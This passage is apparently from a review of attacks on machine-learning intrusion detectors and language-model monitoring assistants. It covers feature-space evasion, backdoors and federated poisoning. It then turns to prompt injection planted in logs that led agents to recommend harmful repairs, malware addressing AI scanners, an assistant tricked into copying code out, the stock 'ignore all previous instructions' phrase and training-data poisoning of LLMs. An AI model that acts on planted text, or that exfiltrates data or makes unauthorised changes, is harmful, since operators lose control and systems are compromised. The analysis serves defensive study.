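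Their attack first averages the three adjustable features over harmless traffic. It then moves the malicious flow slightly towards that average, corrects any value that breaks the rules, and checks whether a substitute model classifies the flow as harmless. It tries changing the duration alone, then the other combinations of the three features. If none works, it takes a larger step, for up to ten rounds. For example, if the malicious flow lasts 0.2 seconds, the harmless average is 10.2 seconds and the first step covers 2% of the gap, the attack first tries 0.4 seconds. An attacker can lengthen the flow by pausing between packets.

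Debicha and colleagues used BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT, two public collections of traffic from test networks of internet-connected devices, and split each equally between a defender and an attacker. One of the defender's models used XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. On BoT-IoT, it caught 100% of the flows in a distributed denial-of-service attack before the attacker altered them and 14% afterwards. On ToN-IoT, the figures were 96% and 38%. Many flows got past the detector after a single step. On ToN-IoT, the flows' duration changed by an average of 0.1 to about 1 second, depending on the attack and the model.

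An attacker could plausibly send this traffic, but the experiment changed flow records and left out a side effect of sending extra packets. A computer that receives data over TCP acknowledges it, so extra packets would often bring extra replies, but Debicha and colleagues held the replies fixed. The attacker's data also came from the same test network as the defender's. A real outsider would have to build an imitation of the victim's network, which would probably be a worse source of data. The detector in the Potsdam replication failed on new recordings from its own environment, even though nobody was trying to evade it. A detector's accuracy and an attack's success rate therefore may not carry over to a new network.

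### Would a real intruder do this?

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues responded in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023). Their evidence included the phishing detector described earlier, whose opponents relied on simple image edits. They argued that criminals choose the cheapest method that works. They also noted that a model is usually one component of a larger system, so attackers may not need to fool it, and fooling it may not be enough. In their view, researchers should measure an attack's cost to the attacker and describe the whole system under attack.

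Researchers who use gradients reply that they are testing the worst case. They argue that defences should be tested against experts even if most attackers are amateurs, since attackers can automate a technique once somebody has published it. Computing time is not an obstacle. Debicha and colleagues needed less than two seconds on average to disguise a flow, whichever model they attacked. It is much harder to get data that resembles the victim's and to find out whether the disguise worked, and cheaper computing does not help with either task.

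Worst-case testing is sound in principle, but the test must include the worst case. Even a stronger criminal could not send web traffic to port 643 and still reach the server. The small limit on changes to each feature also excludes slow scans and split uploads, which criminals already use. Feature-space tests take few resources to run and can show that a model relies on fragile patterns, but they are weak evidence of how many intrusions a deployed detector would miss, and could overestimate or underestimate that number.

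### How far detection fell

Three more 2026 studies used the standard methods. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested eight attacks against 15 models, using 6.3 million flow records from NF-UQ-NIDS, a merger of several public collections. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on small neural networks whose parameters the attacker knew. Soltani and colleagues used FGSM and a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network learns to produce malicious records that another mistakes for harmless ones.

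| Study | Data | Attacker's access | Limit on changes | Before and after, with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alatawi | NF-UQ-NIDS | A substitute neural network | None stated | Average detection of attack flows: 87% before; about 44% of altered flows after |
| Raj and colleagues | ACI-IoT-2023 | Full for two neural networks, transfer for a random forest | 0.01 to 0.1 standard deviations | Accuracy: 99% before; 96% to 29% after for the neural networks, about 27% for the forest |
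| Debicha and colleagues | BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT | A substitute trained on similar data | Three features, ten rounds | Over 90% before; average detection of 49% to 64% after |
| Nasir and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 | Full | 0.3 standard deviations | Accuracy: 94% before; 12% (FGSM) and 9% (PGD) after |
| Soltani and colleagues | NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 | Attacks made on separate models | Only features an attacker can change | F1 of a decision tree on NSL-KDD: 78% before; 64% after the GAN attack |

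(F1 combines the share of attacks that a model catches with the share of its alerts that are correct.)

Only the attack by Debicha and colleagues comes close to traffic that an intruder could send. Soltani and colleagues kept fixed the features that an attacker cannot change, which rules out the most obviously impossible inputs, but they did not establish whether any packets could produce the resulting combination of feature values. Alatawi describes the NF-UQ-NIDS results as a study of features and makes no claim about packets.

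The figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. Alatawi reports that average detection fell from 87% to 67%, but the 67% comes from a test set with 230,879 unaltered attack flows and 205,224 altered ones. Detection of the altered flows alone is about 44%. This matches the 56% average attack success rate in the body of the paper, though the abstract gives 41%.

Raj and colleagues measured accuracy over 12 classes, and altered harmless flows as well as malicious ones. Mistaking a port scan for a flood lowers a model's accuracy, even though the model would still raise an alert. The neural networks' accuracy fell most on harmless traffic, but an intruder usually cannot control other people's traffic. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor measure of how many intrusions would go unnoticed.

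### No architecture wins consistently

Raj and colleagues found that their random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was the most accurate model on ordinary traffic, at 99.98%. With FGSM changes of 0.01, its accuracy fell to 26.8%, while the best neural network still reached 95.5%. They attribute the drop to the way trees split on thresholds such as "more than 500 bytes", since a tiny change can push a flow to the other side of a split. They recommend convolutional neural networks for intrusion detection in hostile settings.

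Alatawi's results partly support them. The random forest there missed about 71% of altered flows, by the same subtraction as above. But LightGBM, which also consists of decision trees with thresholds, held up best, missing about 25%, and a neural network came second at about 32%. Thresholds alone therefore cannot explain why the random forest did so much worse than LightGBM. Debicha and colleagues likewise found XGBoost the most robust of their four models, with an average detection rate of 64% under attack.

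The data may explain these results more than the architecture does. Raj and colleagues gave their models the timestamp and an identifier for each flow. In a test network, researchers run each type of attack at certain times, so a forest could reach 99.98% accuracy partly by learning the schedule, then fail when FGSM slightly changed the timestamps. They report no test of this explanation, but it would account for both the near-perfect accuracy and the sudden collapse. Their "convolutional" network has six fully connected layers and no convolutions, so the experiment doesn't support convolutional networks in particular. At the larger limit of 0.1, PGD reduced the accuracy of all three models to between 28% and 30%.

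Classifier rankings also reverse between studies. The attacks of Soltani and colleagues hardly affected a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a flow from the most similar flows in the training data. On NSL-KDD, its F1 fell from 77.1% to 76.3% under the GAN attack. This type of classifier did worst in the tests by Debicha and colleagues, with an average detection rate of 49%. Their attack moves flows towards the average harmless flow, which would plausibly mislead a classifier that relies on distance.

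Accuracy on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. The published evidence does not support choosing an architecture for its robustness without testing it on the features and traffic of the network it will monitor.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training exposes a model to altered inputs while it learns. In its standard form it solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

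The inner part searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the parameters θ to lower that worst-case loss, averaged over the training data (E). An attack such as PGD approximates the inner part. With ten PGD steps, each parameter update needs ten extra gradient calculations, so training is many times slower, but the finished model runs at its usual speed.

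Nasir and colleagues added penalties to this method, meant to strengthen the network's most vulnerable layers. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 12% with no defence to 27% with ordinary adversarial training and 31% with their version. Accuracy on unaltered traffic stayed at about 95%. The defended model still misclassified about two thirds of the altered inputs, more than the half expected from random guessing.

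Even these figures may overstate how well the defence works. The defended models did slightly better under PGD than under FGSM, which, as explained above, suggests a weak test. The PGD settings also suggest this. Each attack started from a random point and took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by only 0.1 from that point, although the limit was 0.3. The layer penalties also have a flaw. The training procedure could adjust their weights to reduce the total loss, and the easiest way to do so was to make the weights negative. They ended at about −19, so the formula rewarded the instability it was supposed to penalise.

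Alatawi added altered flows to the training data under their own label, "adversarial", which cut the average attack success rate from 56% to 25%. The rate was 3% for FGSM and 5% for PGD, but 44% for ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from repeated queries. Combining this training with an ensemble of LightGBM models cut the average to 3%, and only ZOO still succeeded at all.

Training and testing used the same eight attacks. A second classifier in the same system identified which attack had altered a flow with 97% accuracy, so each attack leaves recognisable marks. The trained detector may have learned to spot those marks, and an intruder who changed packets by hand would leave different ones. Alatawi notes that the system has not been tested on unfamiliar attacks. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, found no benefit from training on PGD examples in their tests, which included attacks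 that shift the overall distribution of traffic. The adversarially trained ensemble was 0.6 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one.

### Voting and checking

Having several models vote gave little protection in Alatawi's tests, even though an attacker has to fool most of them. Attacks got past the three voting schemes between 52% and 60% of the time, about the same as for the average single model. Against PGD, the voting schemes failed 98% of the time. The models had all learned from the same data and shared many weaknesses, so a majority often made the same mistake. Voting also requires the operator to run up to nine models on every flow.

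Olukola and Rahimi use disagreement between models as a warning sign, because an altered flow may fool some models and not others. Their system combines the disagreement among six models with two other signals, the uncertainty of the joint prediction and the distance of the flow from normal training data. They measured the chance that an altered input gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, which would be 50% for guessing. No single signal exceeded 55%, but the combined system reached 94%. An attack that fools all six models in the same way produces no disagreement, and an attacker who knows about the check can search for such an attack. Two attacks designed with full knowledge of the system succeeded 4.2% of the time, though Olukola and Rahimi caution that two variants are too few for a guarantee.

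Input checks can produce many false alarms. Olukola and Rahimi set their threshold to allow a false positive rate of 10%, which would mean up to a million false alerts a day on the network in the earlier example, with its ten million daily flows. The real number would be lower, because their system clears confident predictions before the check, but even 1% of the total would overwhelm a team that already struggles with 10,000 alerts.

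Soltani and colleagues faced a similar trade-off. When their ensemble classifies a flow as harmless, the flow is checked again by an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal traffic. A large error in rebuilding a flow suggests that it is abnormal. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of errors on validation data. If those data are typical harmless traffic, the check will flag 5% of harmless flows, or half a million a day on the example network. On unaltered UNSW-NB15 traffic, their full system had an F1 of 73.6%, compared with 81.5% for the plain nearest-neighbour classifier.

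The autoencoder also contributed less than adversarial training did. On NSL-KDD, the ensemble alone had a detection rate of 72%, which rose to 78% with the autoencoder, 90% with adversarial training, and 93% with both. On UNSW-NB15, the autoencoder added only 0.2 percentage points, with or without adversarial training.

Debicha and colleagues put a filter in front of the detector, with a separate small model for each of the 13 features, and tested two rules for combining the models' outputs. The better rule raised average detection of disguised attacks from 49–64% to 63–74%. The other cut detection from 50% to 39% in one pairing of attacker and defender. Debicha and colleagues point out that the filter leaves the original detector unchanged. However, it can block harmless flows before they reach the detector, and it was trained on examples of the same attack used to test it.

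### Backdoors in flow classifiers

Evasion has to solve the optimisation problem again for each new model. A backdoor lets the attacker choose the disguise in advance and have the model learn to accept it. (Some traffic datasets also use "backdoor" for a type of malware that gives remote access to a computer, which is a different thing.)

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), by Giorgio Severi and colleagues, studied backdoors planted by a clean-label attacker, who can influence some of the training traffic but not its labels or the training process. For example, the attacker might target a classifier that looks for computers controlled by a botnet. While the classifier's operator is collecting training data, the attacker generates harmless traffic containing an unusual pattern, or trigger, such as a run of short connections with particular sizes. The operator correctly labels this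 traffic as harmless, and the model learns to associate the pattern with harmless traffic. Months later, the botnet adds the pattern to its own communications so that the model will classify them as harmless.

Planting a backdoor can take far less data than shifting a detector's overall baseline for normal traffic. In the centroid example, genuine traffic kept pulling the centre back, but it does not counteract a backdoor if it never contains the trigger. If 1,000 flows in a training set of a million carry the trigger, the attacker controls only 0.1% of the data, but every training example that contains the trigger is harmless.

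The model may not learn the rule if other features already separate botnet traffic from harmless traffic. Severi and colleagues therefore used interpretability techniques to estimate which features contributed most to a model's decisions, and built triggers from those features. They found that such triggers could work even when very little of the training data was poisoned. To make the poisoned traffic harder to spot, they also generated triggers with a statistical model of ordinary traffic, so that the combination of values would look natural.

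The limits of traffic space apply both during training, when the attacker must be able to send the trigger in harmless traffic, and later, when the attacker must be able to send it in an attack. Adding the trigger to an attack has side effects on counts, sizes and durations, just as padding does. The two measures of success are the share of triggered attacks that the model lets through and its accuracy on all other traffic. The second matters because an operator testing the new model would notice a drop in ordinary accuracy.

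Ordinary tests miss a well-made backdoor, so operators need to make backdoors harder to plant. They can record where training data came from and cap the share from any one source, as they would against gradual poisoning. They can also train a second model on data from another period or site and investigate flows on which the two models disagree. This helps only if the attacker did not poison both datasets.

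### Poisoning a shared detector

Federated learning gives attackers another way in. Suppose 100 offices each have a gateway that trains a copy of a detector on local traffic. The gateways send their changes to the model, Δ₁ to Δ₁₀₀, to a central server, which averages them:

new model = old model + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀₀)/100.

An attacker who controls one of 100 gateways and wants to change the shared model by Δ* can send 100 × Δ*, because averaging divides each gateway's change by 100. Once the model has nearly converged, the honest gateways' changes are small, so the shared model changes by almost exactly Δ*. If Δ* adds a backdoor, every office receives it with the new model.

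The server can cap the size of each contribution. If the cap is c, the attacker can move the model by at most c/100 in a round. But an attacker who pushes in the same direction every round could move it by 2c over 200 rounds if nothing counteracts the changes. The server can also replace the average with the median of the proposed values for each parameter, which a single gateway can barely influence. This works best when the offices have similar traffic. A factory among 99 law firms has legitimate reasons to send unusual changes, but a median will tend to exclude them, so the shared detector may never learn what normal factory traffic looks like. Some federated systems also encrypt the contributions so that the server can read only their sum. This protects privacy, but it prevents the server from inspecting or capping contributions individually without extra cryptography.

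An attacker may not need to control a gateway to poison the shared model. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (2020), Thien Duc Nguyen and colleagues considered home gateways that learn the normal behaviour of devices such as cameras and smart plugs. In their attack, a compromised device sends small amounts of malicious traffic while the gateway is learning. The gateway works properly, but it learns this traffic as normal and includes it in what it contributes to the shared model. They tested the attack on traffic from 46 devices and found that it could implant a backdoor in the shared model despite the defences then available. Checking that every gateway is genuine would not stop the attack, because the gateway involved is genuine and has not been compromised.

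## 2023–2026: language models that read logs, alerts and requests

Most of the detectors in the earlier experiments reduced traffic to numbers, so an attacker had to mislead them through sizes, counts and timings. A language model also processes the words in a record. When an assistant investigates the upload from the accounts laptop, it may fetch the receiving server's name, the text of its certificate and the browser identifier that the malware sent, all of which the attacker chose. A flow record has almost no room for such text, so the problem starts when a model reads fuller records such as logs and alerts.

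### One text for instructions and data

Websites once had a similar weakness, SQL injection. Many sites built database commands by pasting in a visitor's text, so a visitor who typed SQL, the database language, could change what the command did. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

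A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives the operator's instructions and the log entries as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and calculates how likely each possible next token is:

P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

This calculation uses every token from t₁ to tₙ, whether the operator wrote it or a stranger typed it into a login form. Developers can put markers around the untrusted text and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, but nothing in the calculation reduces the chance to zero.

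*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concludes that prompt injection may never be fully removed. Two years earlier, the NCSC had suggested that it might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). The new position is more pessimistic, because SQL injection can be fixed. David C instead compares prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with higher privileges into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed.

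### How a stranger's words get into a log

Engineers want logs to include failed requests and what the visitor sent, so they can work out what went wrong. When a web server cannot find a page, it often records the address requested, the browser identifier and the page the visitor claims to have come from, and outsiders control the text in all three fields.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues released *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* in August 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026. The paper examines what happens when a language model reads logs and other system data. "AIOps" is short for AI for IT operations. An AIOps agent receives an alert about a fault and queries the logs, performance measurements and traces, which show a request's path from one service to the next. It then names a root cause and proposes a repair or, in some systems, carries it out.

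The researchers wrote a tool that needs no inside knowledge of its target, such as which fields the system logs, which model reads them or whether a person checks the result. It explores the pages and forms that any visitor can reach and puts the attacker's text into every field it can safely alter. It also requests pages that don't exist, because systems tend to log errors. They tried it on SocialNet, a test version of a social network made up of more than 20 small services. The tool sent 120 requests, and the text appeared in 29 records.

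### From a failed request to a harmful repair

In one of their examples, the attacker asks SocialNet to follow a user who does not exist. In place of a username, the attacker enters a sentence that blames the site's errors on a web server fault and suggests a repair. SocialNet rejects the request and logs that no user of that name is registered, which puts the attacker's sentence in the log.

The attack also sends many requests for missing pages. More than 100 errors within 60 seconds trigger an alert, which activates the agent. The agent first checks network errors, lost packets and memory use. At its fifth step, it fetches the web server's log, which contains the planted sentence.

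The attacker's own requests had caused the errors, but the agent then reported that an outdated web server was the cause and recommended installing a new version from a software source that the attacker had named. The agent also looked up the server's exact version number, which the planted sentence hadn't mentioned, and included it in the report. An engineer checking the report would find that this detail was correct.

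The planted sentence offers a false explanation and a matching repair instead of giving the model an order. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking" because it gives the agent an easy way to complete its task. They also tried ten standard prompt injections of the "ignore all previous instructions" type, three times each, on the setup that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and in about half of those runs the agent reported an attack on the system.

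This comparison suggests that a monitoring assistant has two separate weaknesses. It may treat data as an instruction, which is the problem David C describes. It may also believe false evidence, and a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not prevent that, because the assistant must draw conclusions from the logs. Forged records can also fool human investigators, though an experienced one might be suspicious of a user name that contains advice on repairing a web server.

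### How often the attack worked

Pasquini and colleagues tested every combination of three applications, two types of agent, two language models and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 runs. (Their separate breakdown of failures lists 20, which would make it 89%.)

| What varied | Success rate |
|---|---|
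| Application | SocialNet 97%; AstronomyShop, an online shop, 92%; HotelReservation 82% |
| Agent | ReAct 91%; Flash 89% |
| Language model | GPT-4o 96%; GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Return to an older version with known flaws 93%; add the attacker's software source 88%; weaken a security setting 88% |

HotelReservation was the hardest target because the only outside text it recorded was the web address of each request. Web addresses replace spaces and many other characters with codes, which garbled the sentence. In a further test, the agent inspected the system on a schedule rather than in response to an alert. The attack worked in 11 of 15 runs, even with the more resistant model and agent.

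Another language model counted an attack as successful if the agent proposed a repair that matched the attacker's aim. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, so the count is probably about right. But where a person has to approve repairs, a successful attack by this measure would still have to get past that person.

The models tested are also old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and GPT-4.1 resisted more often. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate for an assistant built on a 2026 model. Even a low success rate would leave a risk, because an attacker can try again. If the attack worked 5% of the time, 20 independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, and each failure gives the defender a chance to notice the attack.

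Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to carry over to security operations centres, whose assistants query similar logs in a similar way. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A security assistant is meant to handle hostile input, so it could be harder to mislead with odd log entries than an agent that looks for faults. But the attacker may only need the assistant to close an alert, which is much less than getting an agent to carry out a repair.

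### What attackers have tried

Criminals have begun to write text for security models to read. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described malware that contained an instruction for AI-based security tools to answer "NO MALWARE DETECTED". IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes that case and a newer one reported by the email security company Sublime Security. Phishers had filled emails with harmless text, such as a sportswear newsletter or an entire romance novel, in a font too small for people to see, apparently to make an AI filter rate the whole message as harmless. Luke Wescott of Sublime counted a few dozen different examples in one week of 2026, but had not seen the trick work. It resembles the 2006 attacks that padded a packet with ordinary bytes, which also contained no instruction.

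A real intrusion in March 2026 targeted systems more like a monitoring model. The security company Mandiant investigated break-ins by a group known as UNC6780 or TeamPCP, which had tampered with software that its victims relied on. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports that the group stole credentials for AI services and used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and security scanners based on language models.

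In July 2025, an update to Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, contained a prompt with instructions to delete files and shut down cloud servers. Amazon issued a patch two days later. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes the case alongside several demonstrations by researchers. In one, an email containing an instruction was stored in the database that an email assistant searched for background information, and the assistant then copied the instruction into new emails. A monitoring assistant that keeps notes on past incidents could similarly copy a planted log entry into its notes, where it would remain long after the log itself was gone.

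None of these reports describes an intruder misleading a monitoring assistant through a log entry. Pasquini and colleagues showed that the method works in a laboratory, and the real cases show that some criminals already try to influence security models in other ways. Criminals might have little reason to use this method yet, since few networks let an assistant close alerts or make repairs unsupervised.

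### Malicious requests to the network

Some monitoring models read requests to change the network. In intent-based networking, an operator states a desired result, called an intent, such as priority for video calls in one office, and software works out the settings. *A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection* (2025) points out that current systems treat every intent as authentic, authorised and unaltered. They can check that an intent has the right form, but not whether its purpose is legitimate.

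An attacker with a stolen API key, a password that one program uses to access another, can submit harmful requests that look like routine updates, without having to confuse a language model. Help Net Security's *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* reports on a 2026 study of this threat by researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs, who call it adversarial intent injection. They built two detectors and tested them on 1,100 intents they had created themselves, partly with a language model.

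The researchers wrote 20 attacks for the malicious examples and made nine variants of each. One variant replaced a rule that blocked and logged some traffic with one that silently discarded the traffic and logged less. The researchers then tested whether particular words could identify the malicious requests. A simple classifier with a list of 88 suspicious terms caught only about 10% of them, though 96% of the requests it flagged were labeled malicious.

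The two detectors therefore looked at sequences of up to six consecutive requests. The researchers expected the timing of requests to reveal attackers, and made four versions of the data, in which malicious requests arrived at a steady average pace, at random, increasingly fast or increasingly slowly. One detector, a supervised classifier, caught 75% to 96% of the sequences containing a malicious request, depending on the pattern. The other, an anomaly detector, outperformed every other method on three patterns but missed about a third of the malicious sequences at the steady pace. An earlier detector, which judged each request alone, caught roughly 50% to 60% of malicious cases.

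Part of this improvement may come from counting sequences instead of single requests. A detector that catches 55% of malicious requests has two chances to flag a sequence containing two of them, so if its errors are independent, it will flag about 80% of such sequences (1 − 0.45²) without learning anything about timing. A person also has to review as many as six requests for each flagged sequence.

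The dataset limits what the figures can show about real networks. The researchers invented both the attacks and their timing, and an attacker who needs only one harmful request leaves no pattern. To represent ambiguous cases, they also deliberately labelled 40 malicious intents as benign and 90 benign ones as malicious. This made 12% of the labels wrong, so a detector that recognised every attack would still be scored as making errors. If the 20 attacks and their variants were all the malicious examples, they made up 18% of the data. On a working network the share would be far smaller, and so would the share of alerts that are real. The team plans to add more varied and realistic configurations.

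Checking who sent a request is the more obvious protection. *Enhancing Secure Intent-Based Networking with an Agentic AI* (2026), from the EU research project MARE, recommends strong authentication and a record that ties every intent to a verified identity. These measures would keep out strangers and help investigators afterwards, but they would not stop someone with a stolen key, because the system would attribute the request to the key's owner. An operator could also require a second person with separate credentials to confirm changes that could cut off customers or turn off logging.

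### A backdoor from 250 documents

An attacker might also corrupt the language model before it reads a log. Monitoring assistants often use a general model that another company trained on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter for half of the models and half or double that amount for the rest. Each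 poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The documents were meant to teach the model to write normally until it met the trigger and produce gibberish afterwards.

They measured success with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack worked on that model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

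The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an already trained model to a task. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Whether this worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

This weakens one defence against the poisoning of monitoring models, which is to cap the attacker's share of the training data. A cap of 0.1% would not stop this attack, which used a far smaller share. The cap would have to limit the number of documents from one source, and an attacker could get around that by publishing under many names.

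The experiments don't show that anyone can plant a useful backdoor in a security assistant. A backdoor that makes the assistant produce gibberish would disrupt the analysis of one alert, but it would attract attention. An intruder would rather have the assistant describe an attack as routine maintenance. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents, or whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They state that they demonstrated no complete attack, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters.

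Attackers may find it more practical to poison the data when a model is fine-tuned on an organisation's own incident records, because those records already contain text from outsiders. But Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who can write whole training examples, including the answers. An outsider who plants text in a log normally cannot choose the verdict an analyst later attaches to it, so the figure of 250 documents does not estimate what an attacker would need under this clean-label restriction.

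### Detecting or removing the planted text

One defence is to scan all of the model's input and block suspected injections. Pasquini and colleagues tested three detectors against their attack. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 caught none of the planted text, and DataSentinel, a research system, caught 15%. All three look for signs of prompt injection, and a false explanation of a server error has few of them. David C also warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

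The three detectors raised no false alarms, but a more sensitive method raised many. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state just before it replies. Probes trained in the standard way flagged the attacks, but they also flagged a median of 80% of the same conversations without an attack, 98% of harmless look-alikes and 90% of harmless instructions. The tests used applications that handle material such as files and emails, but a probe with similar error rates would be useless on a busy log.

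Pasquini and colleagues instead remove outsiders' text from the logs before the agent reads them. Their system, AIOpsShield, first sends a unique marker word through every page and form of the application, then searches the logs for it to find where outsiders can write. For each type of record, it builds a template that separates the outsider's text from the rest. It built 84 templates for SocialNet, 132 for AstronomyShop and 12 for HotelReservation. When the agent requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces each outside value with a label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user name failed 500 times. Human investigators keep the original log.

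None of the attacks succeeded with AIOpsShield in place. However, the defence found the vulnerable fields with the same crawler and request generator that the attack used, so the test could not reveal fields that both had missed. The test also didn't include an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it. A cleaned log can still mislead the agent, because an attacker can create misleading events as well as misleading text.

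AIOpsShield seemed to reduce the agent's success rate only slightly. On 12 tasks with three runs each, the agent succeeded 18 times without AIOpsShield and 17 times with it. It failed every run of five tasks in both conditions, so those tasks could not have shown a loss, and the other seven are too few to rule out a modest one.

These tasks involved faults such as a wrong port number, where a visitor's exact words rarely matter. They often matter in security work because the web address in a hostile request may show which flaw the attacker tried to exploit, and a browser identifier may reveal the attacker's tool. An assistant that sees only "URL#16" does not have that evidence. An operator could recover some of it by running ordinary signature software on the original text and passing the assistant only the result, such as the number of the matching signature, but this would not help with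 a new attack that has no signature.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

An operator can limit the damage from attacks that get through. David C repeats the NCSC's 2023 advice to put fixed rules around the model, and cites the principle, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's information should have only that person's privileges. Anyone on the internet can write to a web server's log, so the principle, strictly applied, would give an assistant that reads the log no more privileges than an anonymous visitor.

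A more practical design divides the work between two models. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues use one model to plan the steps from the user's request alone, and a second, without access to tools, to read the untrusted data. Text in the data then cannot add a step to the plan. For the accounts laptop, the plan might be to fetch the flow records, fetch the login records and choose one of three verdicts. Pasquini and colleagues object that defences of this type are hard to apply to incident response, because an investigator chooses what to check next based on what the last log contained. A fixed plan suits routine triage better than a search for an unknown fault.

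The operator can also restrict which tools the model can use. *6G* (2026), a proposal for future mobile networks, lists planted text in tickets, logs and alarms among its threats. It recommends listing the permitted tools for each type of request and checking that the values passed to a tool are within set limits. It acknowledges that an attacker could still cause harm through permitted actions, and that nobody has tested these controls.

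Rules that approve a general type of action can allow harmful uses of it. The most successful repair in the AIOps tests was a return to an older software version, which engineers often do for good reasons. Mandiant's testers persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and it copied confidential code to an account they controlled on GitHub, a code-sharing site. No rule stopped the transfer because the company had approved GitHub as a destination. Limits therefore need to cover the particular account, machine or software version as well as the type of action. For example, an assistant might have permission to isolate one office laptop for an hour, but not the payroll server.

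Restricting an assistant's tools does little against a wrong verdict. An assistant that can only sort alerts still helps the intruder if it marks the data theft as harmless. The operator could let it raise an alert's priority but never lower it. The team would then still have to deal with all 10,099 daily alerts from the earlier example, and reducing that number is the main reason for using the assistant.

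### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve each repair stops the assistant from acting on a planted sentence on its own, but that person needs more than the assistant's report. Pasquini and colleagues chose repairs that an engineer might find reasonable, and the agent made some of them more convincing by adding true details. The researchers did not test how many engineers would have approved the repairs. A reviewer is more likely to notice the deception if the screen shows the original log entry and marks the parts an outsider could have written.

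Approval also takes time, so organisations are likely to reserve it for serious actions and let the assistant close minor alerts on its own. Staff can then recheck a sample of the closed alerts. If the assistant closes 10,000 alerts a day and staff recheck 1% of them at five minutes each, the work takes a little over eight hours, or about one analyst's shift. Random checks can reveal that an assistant often makes mistakes, but they will rarely catch one careful intruder, because a single wrongly closed alert has only a 1% chance of being in the sample.

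Logs of the assistant's activity can also help catch attacks. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious behaviour, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and its use of tools. Attackers usually need several tries, and failed tool calls may expose them early. Nick Biasini of the security group Cisco Talos gives similar advice in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, because saved prompts and responses let investigators reconstruct how someone manipulated a model.

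David C adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for it. For alert triage, an operator can reduce that risk by requiring independent evidence before an alert is closed. If an attacker writes in a log that the server receiving the invoices is an approved backup server, ordinary software can look up the address in the company's own list of backup servers. The attacker cannot write to that list, so the alert stays open.

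## 2023–2026: from voluntary guidance to a baseline standard

Most of the defences described so far come from research papers, and operators can choose whether to use them. From 2023, security agencies and standards bodies worked on minimum security requirements for all AI systems. One result is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It is a baseline standard, meaning a set of minimum requirements that is not specific to one product or sector. The same text applies to a shop's chatbot and to a model that monitors a network, so anyone who runs an intrusion detector has to work out what each requirement means for that detector.

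### Advice from the security agencies

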